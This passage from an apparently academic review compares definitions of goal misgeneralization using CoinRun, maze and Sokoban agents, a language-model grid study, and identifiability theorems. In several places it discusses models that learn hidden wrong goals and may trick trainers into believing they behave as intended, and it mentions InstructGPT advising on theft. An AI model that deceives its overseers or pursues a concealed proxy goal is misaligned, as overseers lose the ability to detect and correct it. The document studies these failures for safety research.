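If the actor had learned the same proxy as the critic, it should have stopped at the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with the permeable wall, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, but the agent kept moving right. The actor's proxy was to move right, while the critic's was to be at the wall. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" and warn that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even when the critic has learned the correct values.

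The two proxies never conflicted in training, where the episode ended at the coin and there was nothing beyond the wall. The result is strong evidence that the components learned different things, but weaker evidence that the agent has two objectives, since the critic does not choose moves after training. It is also a reason for caution about inferring a network's goal from its internals. Predictions based on the critic would have been wrong in all 114 cases, even though it is the obvious place to look for an internal objective because its job is to score situations.

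### Cheese and corners

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

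Mini and colleagues first studied the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes, each with a *decision square* where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. A simple statistical model used three distances to predict which way the mouse would go, and it was right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the model removed a little over a third of the errors. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after controlling for the number of steps needed to get there. A planner that considered how far it had to travel would use the number of steps instead, since walls can make the route to nearby cheese long. The mouse's attraction to the cheese seems to depend partly on how close the cheese looks, which fits the idea of messy, competing drives better than that of a single explicit objective.

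They then looked for where the network represents the position of the cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. By inspecting these, they found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To check that the network used this information, they replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze, over 200 mazes in all. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

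Mini and colleagues could also partly steer the mouse by editing a single activation out of 32,768, which often made it head for the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this control, they averaged the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each target square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that they didn't find. Steering also worked less well for targets far from the path to the top-right corner.

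This is good evidence that a trained network can represent the location of something it pursues. But the cheese is the *intended* goal, and the 11 channels don't explain why the mouse misgeneralizes by heading for the corner. When the researchers inserted activations that represented cheese far from the corner, the mouse ignored that location, just as it often ignored real cheese. The choice between the cheese and the corner is determined elsewhere in the network.

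### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. A type of neural network called DRC learns to play it well without being given a model of the game, and plays better with extra time to compute before moving. Several research teams have asked whether these networks plan, which would bring them closer to Hubinger and colleagues' idea of an optimizer than the mouse is.

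Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. To look for plans, they used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes given the agent's activations did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed this information itself. The decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one example, the network replaced an appealing but blocked route with a longer one. Altering the decoded plans inside the network also steered the agent.

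Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans in a DRC network with 1.29 million parameters. A probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They distinguish having a plan from *search*, which requires generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no representation of a plan's value, and the network's extra computing time did not track the work a standard search algorithm would need. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

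*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, examined the network's parameters as well as its activations and reached a bolder conclusion. It found that 59 of the network's 96 channels store planned moves directly. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The network builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the path and removes it. When two paths compete for a box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The main findings also held in four other separately trained networks.

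On this basis, the 2025 paper claims to show that "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist and that this network's learned value function differs from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, but the strength of a path in the channels doesn't reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because paths grow a few squares at a time and the shorter one tends to connect first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

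The claim is plausible, but it depends on what counts as the objective. Suppose one path to a target takes 6 steps and another takes 10, and the training reward is 0.4 higher for the shorter path. The network also favours the shorter path, but because of the order in which its algorithm works. If only the channel activations count as the mesa-objective, that objective ignores path length and is slightly wrong. If the timing also counts as part of how the network evaluates paths, its objective is closer to the reward, and the trick that made it take the longer path exposed a flaw in its planning. Observers of the corridor also had to decide whether they were seeing an odd preference or a planning mistake, and in this case knowing most of the mechanism isn't enough to decide.

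The researchers suggest that the network's critic probably estimates value by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, path length affects the critic's estimate but not the strength of the paths that the network chooses between. This would be a milder version of the mismatch in CoinRun.

The difference between the network's values and the training reward is benign, as the researchers say. The network still tries to put boxes on targets, and nobody has shown it skilfully pursuing a different goal in a new kind of level. The Sokoban studies are therefore stronger evidence of learned planning than of a misgeneralized goal.

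### Comparing a language model's map with its moves

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined probes with behavioural tests on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model saw a grid written as text and moved one cell at a time towards a goal square. Its moves were less accurate in larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference.

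They also added objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves brought it closer to the key. In another layout, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs and in 75.5% of matched runs without a key, a difference that could be due to chance.

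An observer who saw only the model's behaviour could say that it has a weak extra goal of collecting keys, or that it knows keys usually matter in such puzzles and misjudged this one. Arghal and colleagues also probed the model's activations and recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans for several moves ahead. The model's actions were broadly consistent with the decoded information, which shifted from the general layout towards the next action as the model reasoned in text before each move.

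Comparing the model's actions with its decoded map, as well as with the real grid, separates some errors that look the same in behaviour. If the model steps left when the goal is on the right, but its map puts the goal on the left, it has a false belief and is still pursuing the goal. An observer of the walker that stopped at a locked gate lacked this kind of information. But here the prompt specified the model's goal, so the researchers knew what to look for. A misgeneralized goal comes with no such description, and a probe can decode only the facts it was trained to recognize.

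### A target or a belief?

Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally to looking for goals inside networks. The approach assumes that a network stores its goals in internal states that probes can reach, and it risks mistaking a useful description of behaviour for something inside the network. They suggest that goal-directed behaviour may instead emerge from a system's interaction with its environment, and propose studying it with simulations of many agents.

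The objection is strong against researchers who justify goals by Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a goal as a device for prediction, and then search for the goal as if it had to have a location. It is weaker against Hubinger and colleagues, who defined optimizers by their internal structure from the start. It does not refute the evidence from interventions, since edits to the cheese channels did change where the mouse went.

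The structural approach has a further difficulty even when everything inside the system is visible. Suppose a walker searches for moves that lead to the coin, but its coin detector has jammed and always reports cell 21. It goes to cell 21 in every corridor, just like the walker that searches for cell 21. By the structural definition, the walker with the jammed detector has the right objective and a false belief, while the other is pseudo-aligned. Yet an engineer who opened either one might find the same search program and the same stored number, 21. The walkers differ in how the number got there, because repairing the jammed detector would change the number in its walker, while the other walker has no detector for the number to depend on.

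## Cases on which the definitions give different verdicts

The walker with the jammed coin detector and the walker that searches for cell 21 move identically in every corridor, so only the structural definition could distinguish them. Seven cases from the earlier discussion split the six definitions in different ways: the moved coin in CoinRun, the coin-seeking agent that falls into too wide a gap, the sphere-visiting agent with the upside-down view, the language model that asks "What's 6?", the system with a wrong goal that has so far behaved perfectly, the maze agent that chooses between a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent that collects too many keys. The last two come from experiments by Langosco and colleagues and need a little more detail first.

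### The gem, and the keys

Langosco and colleagues designed the gem experiment so that, unlike in CoinRun, position would favour neither candidate goal. The yellow line that earned the reward in training appeared in a random place in each maze, as did the gem and the red line at test. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding runs in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be roughly 83% to 95%.

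Some of that preference could arise because lines were harder for the agent to see than gems. Ramanauskas and Şimşek reran the original code and found that shrinking the picture from 512 pixels across to the 64 the agent sees made lines vanish about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects to remove the difference and moved the test to 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends. The first agent they trained there still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so visibility doesn't explain the result.

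The second experiment is Keys and Chests, a game that Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019 and Langosco and colleagues built from a Procgen maze game called Heist. Opening a chest uses up one key. In training, chests outnumbered keys two to one, so every key was worth fetching. At test the ratio was reversed, so half the keys the agent went out of its way to collect were useless.

In Keys and Chests, unlike the coin and gem experiments, the proxy was imperfect even in training, because a key earned nothing until the agent used it. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned rewards.

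### Six definitions, seven cases

The verdicts in the table assume a charitable reading of each definition. For objective robustness, an observer may treat some behaviour as mistakes. For the rival-utility definition (Definition 9 by Friedl and colleagues), an agent may fall slightly short of the optimum, and the rival must be something a person would recognize as a goal. The "preferences" column uses a definition inferred from the method of Brown and Young, who don't give one. An asterisk marks a verdict that researchers state in print, and the other verdicts are inferences from the wording.

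| Case | Objective robustness | Agents and devices | Retained abilities | Rival utility | Preferences | Internal objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved coin | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Right goal, level too hard | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Upside-down view | No | Unclear | No* | No | No | Unknown |
| Yellow gem or red line | Depends | Depends* | Depends | Depends | Depends | Unknown |
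| Keys and chests | Yes | Yes* | Yes* | No | Yes | Unknown |
| "What's 6?" | Unclear | Does not apply* | Yes* | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Wrong goal, not yet exposed | Yes* | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Yes* |

The definitions come closest to agreeing on the moved coin in CoinRun. The preference-based verdict depends on treating the end of the level as one of the options. The structural definition can't be applied, because nobody has identified an objective inside the network.

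In the too-hard level, the agent's goal is the coin, so five definitions don't count its failure as goal misgeneralization. The agents-and-devices definition does, because it requires only purposeful movement and low reward. The "no" under retained abilities assumes that brief training wouldn't teach the agent the jump. The rival-utility definition compares the agent with the best possible policy for the same level, so if no policy could cross the gap, the agent does as well as the best policy.

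Shah and colleagues state that the agent with the upside-down view has not misgeneralized its goal. The agents-and-devices verdict is unclear because a goal near the top of the map and a habit of pressing upwards would both predict the agent's path. The agent that got stuck when its view was upside down is the same network, with the same parameters, that skilfully followed a misleading partner. Any objective it contains was there in both tests, so the structural definition can't give "yes" for the misleading partner and "no" for the upside-down view. Read literally, objective robustness and Definition 9 both give "yes" for the upside-down view, since some contrived objective fits any behaviour.

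In the gem case, the training reward, taken literally, was for reaching a yellow line. The test mazes had none, so every possible walk earned zero. By the agents-and-devices definition, any purposeful agent would have misgeneralized, including one that always chose the red line. By the rival-utility definition, no agent would have, because no walk could have earned more. The retained-abilities definition also excludes every agent, since tuning can't help an agent reach something that isn't there. Under objective robustness, no policy can score badly on a reward that is zero everywhere. The preference-based definition can't be applied, because the trained object isn't one of the two options. A useful verdict therefore requires choosing which object should stand in for the yellow line. Langosco and colleagues call the case goal misgeneralization if the agent is meant to collect lines and not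 gems.

Langosco et al. and Shah et al. both list Keys and Chests as a demonstration of goal misgeneralization. The rival-utility definition probably excludes it, because an agent that opens every chest a little late isn't very suboptimal. It qualifies under the preference-based definition because the agent chooses a key it can't use over a chest it could open.

A language model prompted with ten examples asks a needless question, "What's 6?", before answering correctly. Shah and colleagues consider this a clear case of goal misgeneralization. They point out that the agents-and-devices definition is restricted to reinforcement learning, so it doesn't cover this case. Under objective robustness, the verdict depends on whether the ten examples count as training. If they don't, the only training objective was to predict text, and asking a needless question may be consistent with that. Under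 the rival-utility definition, one extra question before a correct answer is hard to call very suboptimal. The preference-based definition counts the case as goal misgeneralization by treating asking first and answering at once as two options to choose between.

A wrong goal can stay hidden without any deception. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. The user always met her friends in restaurants, so the goals "book a restaurant" and "book what she prefers" led to the same bookings until the pandemic began. Hubinger's definition of objective robustness covers the assistant from the start, because the behavioral objective covers every possible situation. He also explicitly classifies a model that deceives its trainers as a failure of objective robustness. The structural definition covers the assistant too if it represents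 the wrong objective internally. The other four definitions judge behavior in a particular test setting, so they don't count the assistant as a failure until someone considers a setting where the two goals differ.

### Ability to achieve the intended goal

The verdict on the too-hard level depends on whether a system must be able to do what its designers wanted for its failure to count as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues require this ability. The best argument for the requirement is practical, since an agent that pursues the coin but can't jump far enough needs training in jumping.

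A system can have a wrong goal and also lack the ability to achieve the intended one. Suppose the CoinRun agent that always runs right enters a level where the coin is on a ledge too high for it to reach, even with more training. It runs past underneath, just as it would run past a coin on the ground. Under the ability requirement, this is a capability failure. If the coin is within reach in the next level and the agent runs past it again, that is goal misgeneralization, although the agent has not changed. The designers most need to know that the agent is indifferent to the coin, and the requirement hides this in the first level.

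Comparing two levels would settle which goal an agent has. The experimenter lowers the ledge or narrows the gap, changes nothing else, and watches whether the agent takes the coin. If it does, the agent failed the original level because it lacked the ability. This test makes the requirement unnecessary for judging the agent, but the requirement is still useful for judging its behavior in a single setting. Shah and colleagues judge single settings because they hold that a system's goals depend on its environment.

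The same problem affects measurements. Some of the test mazes in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* were unsolvable, so a low average score didn't necessarily mean that a mouse had the wrong goal. The paper used the scores of mice trained only on distinguishing levels as a guide to the highest return to expect.

### Low reward

Definition 2.1 requires low reward at test, and Definition 9 requires very suboptimal behaviour. The argument for a condition like these is that people study goal misgeneralization because of the damage a capable agent can do. Without one, any harmless quirk, such as a mouse's habit of going left when two routes to the cheese are equally short, could count as goal misgeneralization.

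In Keys and Chests, how much reward an agent loses by pursuing keys depends heavily on circumstances. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward loses a thousandth of its value for each step of delay. If an agent spends 50 extra steps on useless keys and then opens the last chest, that chest is worth $0.999^{50} \approx 0.95$ of what it would have been. In a level with three chests, the agent loses less than 2% of its total. If it instead gets distracted by the keys in its inventory and never opens the last chest, it loses about a third. Only the second run would count as a serious failure, although the agent has the same preference for keys in both.

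The system with the unexposed wrong goal raises a stronger objection. It loses no reward, and it may be the most dangerous system in the table. Shah and colleagues expect the worst failures of goal misgeneralization to come from models that trick people into believing they are behaving as intended, but their definition doesn't cover such a model while the trick works.

Much of this dispute is about whether the term names an event or a standing condition. An event requires a loss of reward, but an agent can have the condition before it loses any, as a bridge can have a crack before anyone drives over it. Researchers could settle this by using "goal misgeneralization" for the event and keeping "objective robustness" for the condition, which is roughly what the older terms did. They would still need to find out how often a wrong goal that lowers reward only slightly in one set of levels lowers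 it a lot in another. For the keys agent, they could use an adversary that searches for high-regret levels, like the one in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. It might find levels where the useless keys are far from the chests and the agent runs out of time.

### A matter of degree

Most of the definitions give a yes-or-no verdict. Langosco and colleagues defend this sharp distinction by arguing that goal misgeneralization is a natural category with its own causes and problems, much like adversarial robustness failures (in which small deliberate changes to an input fool a model). A designer deciding whether to release a system also needs a yes-or-no answer.

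Their own results look more gradual. In one series of mazes, they placed the cheese at random in an upper right region whose size they varied from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Even the standard CoinRun agent, trained with the coin always at the end, missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it didn't ignore the coin completely. Shah and colleagues, however, found almost no such effect in their version of the agent.

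Shah and colleagues explicitly describe a spectrum of goals. In their Tree Gridworld, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. The agent learns continuously in an environment that never resets. At first it is so bad at chopping that any improvement earns it more reward, so its experience fits every goal from "chop sustainably" to "chop as fast as possible". Once it becomes competent, it chops down nearly all the trees and earns almost no reward for a long time. Later it learns to leave the trees alone when few remain, and the population recovers.

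The researchers tracked this by measuring the agent's *affinity* for trees, where 0 roughly matches random behaviour and 1 matches chopping as greedily as possible. By the end, the affinity was near zero with one to six trees left and rose sharply at seven. A yes-or-no verdict would require a cutoff somewhere on this scale, and the agent's affinity rose and fell across much of it.

A large set of agents trained in the same way provides better evidence than any single example. If goals differ in kind, most agents should strongly prefer one option or the other. Among the 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a yellow line, several had no preference between the gem and the red line and were just as skilful as the majority that went for the gem. When they trained another 100 on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly,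 and many had no strong preference. These results favour a scale over two separate categories, at least for choices between objects in very small mazes. They are weaker evidence about CoinRun, where the alternative to the coin is a direction.

### Who decides what the designers intended

No measurement of the agent will show whether it should have chosen the gem. A distinction that Shah and colleagues borrow helps explain why. The *ideal objective* is what the designers have in mind, the *design objective* is what they use to build the system, and the *revealed objective* is the one that best describes the system's behaviour. Goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design objective and the revealed objective. In the gem experiment, the design objective rewards yellow lines but does not specify what the agent should do in mazes without them.

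Judging an agent by the design objective keeps the designers from changing the standard after seeing the test result, because they wrote it down beforehand. But a reward function can contain values that never came up in training. Suppose it mistakenly gives 100 points for walking into lava, and no training level has lava. At test, an agent that avoids lava would then count as having the wrong goal.

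The ideal objective avoids this absurdity, and it is what people ultimately care about. But the designers may have had no preference between gems and red lines until somebody offered the agent both. The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained show a further problem. The same training led some to the green line and others to the gem, so some of them are wrong whichever object a designer claims to have wanted. It seems fairer to blame the training, which never distinguished the two objects.

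Training records could sometimes settle what training rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps its training included so few harmful questions that the feedback fitted the goal "give an informative answer" as well as the intended one, and the model's goal misgeneralized. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training. If they preferred answers like this one, the model did what training rewarded, and its goal didn't misgeneralize. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open. The raters' comparisons on harmful questions would show which explanation is right.

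The gem experiment has no such records to check, since its reward never covered the choice. The designers would have to say before the test which object a good agent should take. Alternatively, the system could keep many functions that fit the training data and defer to a person wherever they disagree, a remedy that Shah and colleagues discuss. In the gem maze, some of those functions would send the agent to the gem and others to the red line, so the agent would stop and ask. However, a system that acts only when all the functions agree may ask about almost everything.

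## Whether any of the definitions can be tested

To test what goal an agent has learned, a tester should name the supposed goal before seeing any results, just as designers say in advance which object a good agent should take. The tester should then put the agent where a different goal would lead to different behaviour. Few choices should be left until after the test, since a tester who can pick the list of goals, the error rate and the threshold after seeing the data can usually reach either verdict. The permeable wall in CoinRun came close to this standard, because an agent whose goal was to be at the wall would have stopped there.

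Most of the definitions leave many such choices open. Theorems about inferring goals from behaviour show that more data would settle some of these choices, but that others would stay open no matter how long the tester watched.

### Unlimited experiments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) introduce the terms *representational* and *experimental* unidentifiability for the two kinds of ambiguity that Langosco and colleagues cite. Representational unidentifiability arises because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agent's choices. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This is harmless except when the reward is the same for every state. Such a reward fits any behaviour and no experiment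 can exclude it, so the tester has to assume that the agent prefers some states to others.

Further observation can remove the experimental kind. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest route to square x. It may value only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y, which it visits whenever a shortest route passes through it. Moving the walls shows that the agent does value y. Another arrangement shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

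If the experimenter can decide what every action does in every state, a short series of experiments removes experimental unidentifiability altogether. The procedure has two stages:

1. The experimenter groups the states in pairs. In each state, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state, so its choice shows which of the two it prefers. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for its favourite state, and a similar series finds its least favourite.
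2. In every other state, the agent chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. The experimenter adjusts $\alpha$ until the agent is nearly indifferent, which places that state on a scale from 0 to 1.

For $d$ states and an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the number of experiments grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. In the 21-cell corridor, a state consists of the walker's cell and the coin's cell, so there are 441 states. Nine experiments would find the best state, nine more would find the worst, and seven more would determine the values of all the others to within 0.01.

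In the discussion under *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a commenter used this result to define a mesa-objective without looking inside the network. The experimenter divides the world into an agent and an environment, puts the agent in every physically possible environment, and records what it does. Any objective that fits all these records counts as a mesa-objective, while one that fits the records from only some environments counts as a behavioral objective. The idea is attractive because two testers with the full records would have to agree on the mesa-objective.

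The commenter acknowledged three technical caveats. The theorem keeps the same states and actions in every environment, so an experimenter couldn't add a gem to the mazes unless the set of states already included mazes with gems. It covers only finite sets of states and actions, which excludes a robot whose position varies continuously. It also assumes that the agent acts optimally in each environment.

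The assumption of optimality is demanding because the agent must understand each new set of rules, which a trained network often has no way to do. Suppose the experimenter picks two states in the corridor and secretly rewires the controls so that whichever move the coin-walker makes in either state takes it to the other, while the opposite move would leave it where it is. The coin-walker then goes back and forth forever, which is optimal only if it values both states equally. Repeating this with every pair of states rules out every reward except a constant one. The same would happen with the right-walker or any other policy that is a fixed rule from states to moves, so the method would fail to identify a goal even for a perfect coin-seeker.

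The commenter later withdrew this version and swapped the two terms, because an optimizer can act against its own objective. A person may want to be happy, for instance, and still often do things that don't make them happy. After the swap, the behavioral objective was whatever fits every environment, and a mesa-objective was whatever fits some subset of them. The commenter also recognized that a constant reward might be the only one that fits every environment. In that case, the system might have no coherent goal, or it might pursue different goals in different groups of environments.

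The revised version avoids the absurd result about the coin-walker but loses the main advantage of the original, because a mesa-objective inferred from a subset of environments needn't predict behaviour outside that subset. The tester is therefore no better off than before.

Another commenter objected that no sharp line divides an agent from its environment. They argued that people draw such lines in their descriptions of the world, and that an agent's parts are entangled with everything around them, so nobody can move "the same agent" from one environment to another. The first commenter replied that some line is necessary to specify whose objective is in question, and that the line is clear in reinforcement learning. Demski agreed that the division is unproblematic while engineers control both sides during training, but he distrusted theories that rely on it heavily and thought it unrealistic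 to check every environment.

The objection has little effect on tests in CoinRun, where the network and the game are separate files. It matters more for a system that keeps notes on a shared computer and consults them before acting. If the experimenter moves the system to a new computer without its notes, it may behave quite differently, and testers could disagree about whether the move changed the environment or the agent.

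A more realistic experimenter can only rearrange walls. Amin and Singh simulated this in a 10-by-10 grid with one square worth 10 points, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even the best of many estimates based on a single maze was wrong by more than 5 points on at least one square. For repeated experiments, they proposed choosing each maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They proved that this rule needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy to eliminate about as many reward functions. A tester of goal misgeneralization could likewise choose the levels on which the candidate goals differ most.

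### Agents that make mistakes

Unlimited experiments identify a goal only if the agent pursues it optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption of optimality and suppose that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. The observer must split the policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

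Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy $\pi$, since some planner turns any reward into $\pi$. This formalizes the dispute about the right-walker.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and they show that three absurd explanations are always among the simplest. Applied to the right-walker, these are:

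- It wants nothing, and its planner turns any reward into walking right.
- It gets a point for each step to the right, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It loses a point for each step to the right, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof starts from the simplest compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs. Each of them is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes equally little extra code. So if "wants the coin and plans well" fits a walker's behaviour, "hates the coin and plans as badly as possible" fits too and is about as simple.

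This argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which the few extra lines are short. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe people's many biases. That is less plausible for a coin-seeking program in a corridor, whose goal and search procedure are both easy to describe. Even then, simplicity can't distinguish the sensible explanation from its mirror image.

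Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which specify what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable mistake and don't come from the behaviour itself. Every definition that gives usable results contains one. The calculations for agents and devices assume that agents make random mistakes at a constant rate, and the preference scores assume Boltzmann-rational choices. Friedl and colleagues assume that a capable agent makes no mistakes. A tester can defend one of these assumptions as reasonable for a particular kind of system, but should do so before the test because the results can't justify it. The theorems concern only behaviour, so evidence from a network's training or internals could still support one explanation over another.

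### Predicting unseen behaviour

A tester who can't identify an agent's goal might still be able to show that it won't do certain things. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate when this is possible. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to an internal causal model of its world, and that the observer can see the utility it is maximizing. They also assume *grounding*, meaning that the agent's model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment.

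In their main example, a medical AI system chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Among these patients, A always works and B works half the time. The system then chooses for patients who all take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at this level. It seems obvious that the system will choose A.

But the training data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond if they had that blood pressure. Something hidden, such as fitness, might influence both a patient's blood pressure and the response to treatment. In the worst case, B would work for all of them and A for none. The system would then expect A to do better than B by

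$$0.4 \times (1 - 0.5) - 0.6 = -0.4,$$

so it would choose B. Its behaviour in training would be exactly the same as that of a system that went on to choose A.

In simple cases like this one, where the decision doesn't affect the variable $z$ that the shift fixes and the agent has no other information, the observer can rule out B only if

$$P(z)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_A[Y \mid z] - \mathbb{E}_B[Y \mid z]\big) > 1 - P(z).$$

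Here $P(z)$ is the share of training cases that already had the new value, and $\mathbb{E}_A[Y \mid z]$ is the average utility of choosing A in those cases. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the condition can hold only if more than half of the training cases already had the new value. If the coin is in cell 1 in 2% of the training walks, the observer can't rule out a walk in either direction.

That is too pessimistic for the corridor, where a programmer places the coin and nothing hidden links its position to the reward. Bellot and colleagues show that making assumptions of this kind, or watching the agent in several environments, tightens the bounds. However, if the agent knows that blood pressure will change but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

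Goal misgeneralization breaks the assumption that the observer can see the agent's utility, since the agent may have learned a proxy. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system that maximizes its own notion of health, $Y^*$, instead of the measured one, $Y$. If the observer knows only that $Y^* = 1$ with probability at least $\alpha$ whenever $Y = 1$, then the system's preference for A over B is at least

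$$\alpha\,P_A(z, Y = 1) - 1,$$

where $P_A(z, Y = 1)$ is the probability that a patient treated with A has blood pressure $z$ and recovers. With $\alpha = 0.9$, this comes to $-0.64$. With $\alpha = 0$, it is $-1$, the lowest value possible, so the training data provide no information. Bellot and colleagues present this as a sign that behaviour under a proxy can still have useful limits. However, the expression can never exceed zero, so this particular bound can't rule out a decision even when $\alpha = 1$. An observer would need a stronger assumption about how the proxy relates to the reward.

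These results limit what a tester can conclude about environments that nobody has tried, though the tester can still put the coin in cell 1 and watch what happens. The limit matters most for a system whose wrong goal has not yet affected its behaviour.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of how strongly observed behaviour supports a particular goal, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It compares how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a given utility function $U$ with how well we can predict them by assuming that it is choosing at random.

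To model an agent that pursues $U$ with some degree of skill, they take an expected score that some policy could achieve and find the most random policy that achieves it. Doing this for every achievable score gives a family of policies, $\Pi_U$, that ranges from the worst possible to the best possible. The measure uses the member of this family that best predicts the observed policy $\pi$:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

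The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before a decision, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has.

In their example, a mouse chooses once between left and right, and goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best model in the family also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and its average log-probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. Random guessing scores $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

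The corridor allows ten such choices, so the maximum is 6.93. With the coin in cell 1, the walkers score as follows:

| Walker at test | MEG towards cell 21 | MEG towards the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 6.93 | 0.001 |
| Right with probability 0.999 at each step | 6.81 | 0.001 |
| Towards the coin | 0.001 | 6.93 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Right and left in turn | 0.001 | 0.001 |

These numbers match the verdicts most people would want. The first two walkers are strongly directed towards the wrong goal, the coin-walker towards the right one, and the last two towards neither. The tester doesn't need prior weights for goals or devices, or an assumed error rate, and multiplying the rewards by 10 doesn't change the results.

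MEG could therefore replace only part of the agents-and-devices comparison. Its only alternative to a goal is random choice, so a wind-up toy that always goes right gets the maximum score. The agents-and-devices method can include biased devices on its list, which allows for the possibility that the right-walker is a biased mechanism. A tester who uses MEG in effect rules out that possibility in advance.

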